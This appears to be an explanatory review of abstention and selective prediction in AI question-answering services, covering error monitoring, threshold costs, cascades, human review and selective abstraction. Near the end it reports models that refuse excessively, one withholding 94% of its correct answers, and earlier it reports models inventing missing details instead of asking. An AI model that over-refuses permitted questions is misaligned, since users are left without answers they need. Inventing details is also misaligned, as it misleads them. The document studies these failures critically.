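The most direct check is to grade a random sample of released answers. Complaints are a poor substitute because users report only the errors they notice. The sample has to be large when the error rate is low. Suppose selective risk has been 2%, and the operator wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4% and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm.

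Meeting these requirements takes about 425 graded answers, with an alarm at 14 or more errors. At a 2% error rate, the sample would contain 8.5 errors on average, and the chance of an alarm is 5.0%. At 4%, the average is 17 errors and the chance of an alarm is 80%. Raising that chance to 90% would take about 620 answers. Larger rises take fewer answers to detect, and 130 would be enough for the retailer's rise from 4.8% to 10.4%.

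A team that grades 20 answers a day would need three weeks to collect 425 graded answers. If the service releases 5,000 answers a day, about 2,100 more wrong answers would reach users in that time. Monitoring ten groups separately with the same sensitivity would take 4,250 graded answers. An automatic grader could speed this up, but its mistakes could hide such a small rise in errors or make one appear when there is none.

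The operator should also grade a sample of withheld drafts. If most of them are right, the threshold has become too strict, perhaps because the model has improved. The released answers can't show this, or how many errors a lower threshold would let through, which the operator needs to know before lowering it.

### Warning signs that need no grading

Some changes can be detected from the questions and confidence scores before anyone grades an answer. Coverage and the distribution of confidence scores are easy to track. Saeed and colleagues tested several automatic alarms on simulated streams of 200 familiar questions followed by 200 that included changed ones. One alarm adds up small departures from normal and goes off when the total passes a limit. When it tracked how much each new question differed from the familiar ones, it detected a complete change of subject in 97% or 98% of streams,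 after about 12 questions on average.

This alarm almost never detected a change when the subject stayed the same but some answers became more common. Confidence scores missed these changes too, because each question was still of a familiar kind. Another test compared how often the model chose each option with the usual frequencies. It detected 95% of these changes for the smaller model and 99% for the larger one, after about 36 questions, but raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of unchanged streams, respectively. An assistant that writes free text has no fixed list of options, but its operator could sort questions by topic and compare the counts in the same way.

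An alarm shows that something has changed, but not whether the answers are worse. After one of the changes in answer frequency, for example, the larger model was about as accurate as on its familiar tasks. Switching to a stricter threshold after an alarm is a sensible precaution while people grade a sample, but it may not restore the error limit. When Saeed and colleagues' streams turned to general knowledge questions, the fixed threshold gave error rates of 27% for the smaller model and 16% for the larger. With a switch to a stricter threshold, the rates were 9.9% and 12.5%, which left the larger model above the 10% limit.

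### Recalibrating on new questions

If grading confirms that errors have risen, the operator needs a new threshold based on current questions. Salem and colleagues measured how many graded examples this takes by moving Llama-3.1-8B from one set of exam questions to another. They kept the 10% error limit and compared calibrating the threshold on the new questions alone with calibrating it on the old and new questions together.

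| Graded new questions | Coverage, new questions only | Coverage, old and new together |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | 32.7% |
| 50 | 27.7% | 33.7% |
| 100 | 55.9% | 35.8% |
| 250 | 68.2% | 38.6% |
| 500 | 70.4% | 41.7% |

Coverage is zero at 25 questions because certifying a 10% limit takes at least 29. Grading more than 250 added little coverage. Including the old questions raised coverage when there were few new ones, but by 100 new questions it was lowering coverage, because the old questions were harder and kept the threshold strict. Pooling the two sets is not safe in general, because easier old questions could make the threshold too loose.

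Hurried grading can waste much of this effort. When Salem and colleagues reversed a random 5% of the grades in Qwen3-4B's calibration set, coverage fell from 85% to 57%, and with 10% reversed it fell to 9%. Most of the answers were right, so most of the reversals marked right answers as wrong, which led the system to answer fewer questions. Marking wrong answers as right would lead it to answer more questions.

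## What should a system do with the questions it does not answer?

Abstention moves work from the model to somebody else. Suppose a service receives 10,000 questions a day and releases answers to 70% of them. If staff spend five minutes on each of the remaining 3,000, they need 250 hours a day, which is the work of about 42 people with six productive hours each. If the operator has no such team, users have to find the answers themselves or go without.

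### The price of a withheld answer

The best threshold depends on the costs of wrong answers, reviews and lost users. Suppose a wrong answer costs £40 on average, and staff time costs £30 an hour, so a five-minute review costs £2.50. Suppose also that 2% of the people who don't get an immediate answer stop using the service, and that losing each of them costs £50. That adds an average of £1 to the cost of each withheld answer. The table compares three thresholds for the 10,000 questions.

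| Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong answers released | Staff hours | Cost of errors and reviews | Cost including lost users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8% | 720 | 83 | £31,300 | £32,300 |
| 70% | 3% | 210 | 250 | £15,900 | £18,900 |
| 50% | 1% | 50 | 417 | £14,500 | £19,500 |

An operator who ignores the cost of losing users would choose 50% coverage, but 70% is cheaper when that cost is included. If a wrong answer cost only £10, 90% coverage would be cheapest.

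With a calibrated score, the break-even rule gives the threshold. If a wrong answer costs £40 and a withheld one costs £3.50, answering is cheaper than withholding only when the answer has more than about a 91% chance of being right. This assumes staff answer every withheld question correctly. If they get 5% of them wrong, withholding costs another £2 per question on average, and the threshold falls to about 86%.

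A system can just reply "I don't know", which saves staff time but leaves the question unanswered. It has several other options, and the right one depends on why the score was low.

### Asking a clarifying question

If a user asks "Is it open on Sunday?" without naming a shop, the system has to ask which shop and then answer the question. A larger model or a better search will not help.

Systems often struggle to recognise when to ask for clarification. A low confidence score may come from an unclear question or from a gap in the model's knowledge, and *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that existing abstention methods don't distinguish the two. Models also tend to ask too rarely. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a benchmark in which ten models had this tendency, and it grew worse as conversations went on. In another benchmark it cites, models invented missing details for a software command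 instead of asking for them. Research reviewed in *CLAIM* (2026) found that even models that can solve complete problems often can't identify which fact is missing from an incomplete one.

A good clarifying question can also make people less careful. In the *Is That Clear?* (2026) experiment, participants who received clarifying questions felt better understood and were more satisfied with the response, but they spent less time reviewing it and were more willing to use it unchanged. When the response broke one of their requirements, they were more likely to leave the mistake in if the model had asked them about that requirement. People may assume a system has followed an instruction because it asked for one, so the completed answer needs its own confidence check.

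### Searching for more evidence

When the model lacks a fact, the system can search for documents and score a new draft. It releases the draft if the score is now high enough and abstains if it isn't.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applied this method to a language model that grades other models' answers. When the judge was too uncertain, it read retrieved text and tried again, abstaining if its uncertainty then exceeded a second threshold. Across four sets of questions, retrieval reduced the judge's uncertainty on 68% to 85% of items but increased it on 14% to 29%. The increases were most common where the text was only partly relevant or the sources disagreed. Greater uncertainty is sensible in those cases, and the second threshold lets the judge abstain.

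A search can also raise confidence without making the answer more reliable. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) gave models only the top-ranked passage, which often left out part of the evidence. Token probabilities then became a weaker guide to whether the passage supported the answer, and were sometimes higher for unsupported answers than for supported ones. A model can assign high probability to a fluent answer written from memory, even when the passage contains nothing on the subject. Adding a second passage restored much of the signal in the cases prone to this reversal, but further passages can bring in distracting material.

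Answers that a system accepts only after gathering extra evidence tend to be wrong more often than those it accepts at first. In *Selective "Selective Prediction"*, Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues (2024) built a system that asked the model smaller questions about an image when its confidence was low. With a 10% error limit, this raised the coverage of LLaVA-1.5 from 25.1% to 45.4%, but selective risk rose from 8.2% to 11.3%. Those figures imply that about 15% of the additional answers were wrong. The operator therefore has to calibrate the whole procedure, including the search for extra evidence, because a threshold that is safe for first drafts may be unsafe for later ones.

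### Passing the question to a stronger model

In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and questions on which it has low confidence go to a more expensive model. If the second model can also abstain, a cascade can reduce the human workload considerably. Suppose the second model answers 1,800 of the 3,000 withheld questions and gets 5% of them wrong. Staff time falls from 250 hours to 100, while the selective risk of the two models combined rises from 3% to 3.4%.

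Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, tested cascades chosen from eight models on five benchmarks. For the same budget, the accuracy of two-model cascades was 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points higher than that of the best single model. Allowing three or more models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points. These cascades save money for a service that answers every question, but the last model always answers, so an operator who wants to limit errors still needs a threshold at the end. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) notes that the rules for passing a question on don't themselves check the error rate at each stage.

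Cascades fail on questions that every model gets wrong. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) explains why low confidence is an imperfect reason to escalate. The small model can handle easy questions, and both models fail on the hardest ones, so the larger model helps only with those in between. If the confidence score mostly reflects difficulty, the first questions escalated will be those neither model can answer. The paper abandoned its test of the signal on PopQA, the set of obscure factual questions, because both models lacked the necessary knowledge. A search would have been a better remedy there. The larger model can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, so *Signed Rescue Routing* (2026) trains its selector to predict whether the replacement will help or harm.

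Calculating the signal may cost more than it saves. Semantic entropy identified the small model's mistakes well on school maths problems, with an AUROC of 0.871, but Pishehvar and colleagues drew ten samples per question to calculate it. If the small model generates *k* samples for every question and passes a share *r* of questions to the large one, the cascade is cheaper than always using the large model only when a large-model answer costs more than *k*/(1 − *r*) times as much as a small-model one. With ten samples and 30% of questions passed on, this threshold is 14.3. The larger model in their maths test was about 12 times the size of the smaller, so if cost is proportional to size, sending it every question would have been cheaper at that rate.

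### Handing the question to a person

A person can call the shop, open the customer's file or notice that the question makes no sense, and can be held responsible for the answer. But staff time doesn't grow with the number of questions, so an operator has to decide which ones staff should review. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the order of review should depend on how likely the draft is to be wrong, how much harm it would do, whether a reviewer could fix it and how long that would take. Reviewers can therefore check a draft about an eviction notice before one about a shop's opening hours, even if the second is more likely to be wrong.

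There is little evidence on whether reviewers catch the errors sent to them. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes a system that extracts details from clinical trial plans. Two experts split the review of the 40 extractions in which the model had least confidence, and they confirmed 35. They also confirmed all 24 in a random sample of the others. Selecting by low confidence therefore found more disputed items than random selection would, but most reviews of the low-confidence items changed nothing. Without an independent record of the right answers, nobody can tell whether the experts were confirming sound work or missing mistakes.

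Reviewers may miss some errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that found that people who work with automated aids make errors of commission, by following wrong advice, and errors of omission, by overlooking problems the aid did not flag. Showing reviewers the withheld draft makes errors of commission more likely. Asking them to decide before they see the machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance, but it also eliminates most of the time savings from the draft. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people making judgements with help from an AI system they knew was usually right, and concludes that it is difficult to give such people meaningful help.

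The share of errors that reviewers catch matters as much as the threshold. If 900 of the 3,000 withheld drafts are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those errors, 180 wrong answers still reach users, almost as many as the 210 among the answers released automatically. An operator can measure this share by placing drafts with known errors in the review queue. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about software, where a process can include a human reviewer who sees too little, arrives too late, has no practical way to check the work or has no authority to stop it.

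Errors of omission raise a different worry, that people will become less careful with the answers the system does release. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this on 599 people in the United States. Each participant read 18 responses to general questions, from a system that either answered them all or declined two or four. Participants did not rate the answers from the declining systems as more accurate or more confident.

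This result is reassuring, but the experiment was a weak test of the worry. The researchers chose which questions to decline without regard to whether the system would have got them right, so half of the answers were false in every group and participants had no reason to trust the remaining answers more. With a good selector, the remaining answers would be more accurate, and after months of accurate answers people might well stop checking. The participants were also ordinary users, not professional reviewers.

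### Saying less

All the options so far treat an answer as a single item that is right or wrong, but most answers contain many claims. A biography or a contract summary may contain dozens, and the model may assign high confidence to all but two or three. A system that treats the text as a single item must either withhold the sound claims along with the doubtful ones or release them all.

The simplest remedy is claim removal. The system splits the text into short statements, scores each one and deletes those below the threshold. This can leave gaps, and it can mislead even when every remaining statement is true. For example, an answer about a maternity grant might say that the grant isn't available in Scotland. If the system deletes that statement because its score is low, a reader in Scotland is worse off than with the full answer.

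#### Selective abstraction

A doubtful detail often has a vaguer version that the model can be sure of. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, use this fact in a method they call selective abstraction. It works in five steps:

1. The model writes its full answer.
2. The model splits the answer into separate claims and states its confidence in each.
3. For every claim below the threshold, it writes a series of less and less specific versions, ending with no claim at all, and scores those too.
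4. The system keeps the most specific version that passes the threshold.
5. The model joins the selected claims into a readable text.

Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.60 to the statement that Amelia Earhart was born on 24 July 1897, 0.72 to "born in July 1897", 0.90 to "born in 1897" and 0.97 to "born in the 1890s". With a threshold of 0.85, claim removal would delete her date of birth, while selective abstraction would replace it with "born in 1897".

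Coverage needs a new definition here, since every question gets some answer. Goren and colleagues define it as the share of the original information that survives. They measure the information in a claim by how far it narrows the field:

information = 1 − ln(number of things the claim fits) / ln(number of things of that kind)

Wikidata, a public database, listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. Because fewer people were born in London, "born in London" scores higher for information (0.39) than "born in England" (0.28). Replacing the city with the country therefore keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting the claim keeps none. Selective risk is then the share of remaining claims for which a fact-checking program finds no support in Wikipedia. In a test on 500 claims marked by hand, the program was right about 92% of the time when it called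 a claim correct.

The researchers tested five models on two benchmarks. In FactScore, models write biographies of notable people, and in LongFact, they write detailed explanations in 38 subjects. The table shows the area under the risk-coverage curve, in per cent, where lower is better. Each comparison uses only the range of coverage that both methods reached.

| | FactScore, removal | FactScore, abstraction | LongFact, removal | LongFact, abstraction |
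|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 14.0 | 12.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 | 44.6 | 36.4 | 29.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.0 | 59.0 | 32.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 47.0 | 40.3 | 15.8 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 45.9 | 41.1 | 30.3 | 27.3 |

Selective abstraction did better in all ten comparisons, reducing the area by an average of 20.7% on FactScore and 13.2% on LongFact. Compared with a simpler method, in which the model rewrites each doubtful claim without preparing a graded series, the reduction was smaller, at about 7% and 8%. Giving models a single instruction to write only at a level of detail they were sure of worked less well than working claim by claim. At equal coverage, the error rate was higher by an average of 12 percentage points on FactScore and 10 on LongFact.

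For most of these models, the areas are still high. Making claims vaguer can't fix a biography that is largely invented, and a false claim with a high score passes through unchanged. The model can also drop or alter a claim when it joins the text together in the last step, though Goren and colleagues found high retention. The extra steps take about as much time as asking the model to reason for longer.

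A more basic limit is that users sometimes need the exact detail. Someone who asks for the deadline for an appeal gains little from "within a few weeks", and a vague dose of a medicine could be dangerous. Human and automatic raters generally preferred the abstracted texts to the originals, but they were reading general factual prose. A product that handles deadlines, doses or prices should pass a doubtful figure to a person instead of making it vaguer.

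### How users respond to abstention

People dislike being refused an answer, even when the alternative is a false answer. Nahar and colleagues asked participants to rate their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5. Participants rated true answers highest, false answers second and refusals lowest, although they recognised that the false answers were less accurate. The table gives the average ratings for refusals.

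| | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2 refusals in 18 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 refusals in 18 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The reason given for a refusal was a short phrase, such as that the system had found conflicting information. Giving a reason helped when refusals were rare, but when they were frequent the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Explaining refusals is therefore a poor substitute for answering more questions.

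Despite these ratings, participants in all five groups judged the system as a whole about equally. The exception was people with a strong general preference for definite answers, who rated the system 0.41 points higher when it never refused. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, so the users most likely to complain about abstention may be among those who need it most.

Field evidence is more favourable to abstention. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant that answers questions from more than 4,000 World Bank reports. When the reports don't support an answer, it says "I don't know", gives a brief reason and suggests another way to ask. More than 2,200 people in 116 countries used it over five months. The researchers interviewed 20 of them, and most welcomed the abstentions. Some took them as a sign that evidence on a subject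 was missing, and others rephrased their question until they got a result. One said of the assistant, "It does not fabricate". Such trust could lead people to stop checking its answers, though interviewees said they checked claims that surprised them.

The 20 interviewees were professionals who needed sources they could cite, and people willing to be interviewed may like a product more than most. Two saw abstention as a shortcoming. One warned that if the assistant kept saying "I don't know", "I'm just going to go and use Google". Another interviewee found the phrase rude and wanted the assistant to suggest what the user might have meant. Several wanted it to point them to other sources when its own library had nothing.

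Abstaining protects a user who then turns to another source, such as Google, only if that source is more reliable than the withheld answer. Suppose a system leaves 3,000 people without an answer each day, and 10% of them turn to an assistant that is wrong 30% of the time. They receive 90 wrong answers a day, none of which counts toward the first system's selective risk. If the withheld drafts had an 80% chance of being right, those users would have done better with the drafts.

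This danger is greatest when a system has a strict error limit and a weak confidence score. In Srinivasan and colleagues' tests, a model with a 10% error limit answered only about 4% of one set of questions and withheld 94% of its correct answers. Nahar and colleagues cite a language model whose answers had the lowest error rate in a test, but which refused 57% of the questions it should have answered. A deployer can look for this problem by asking a sample of people what they did after an abstention and checking the answers they ended up with.
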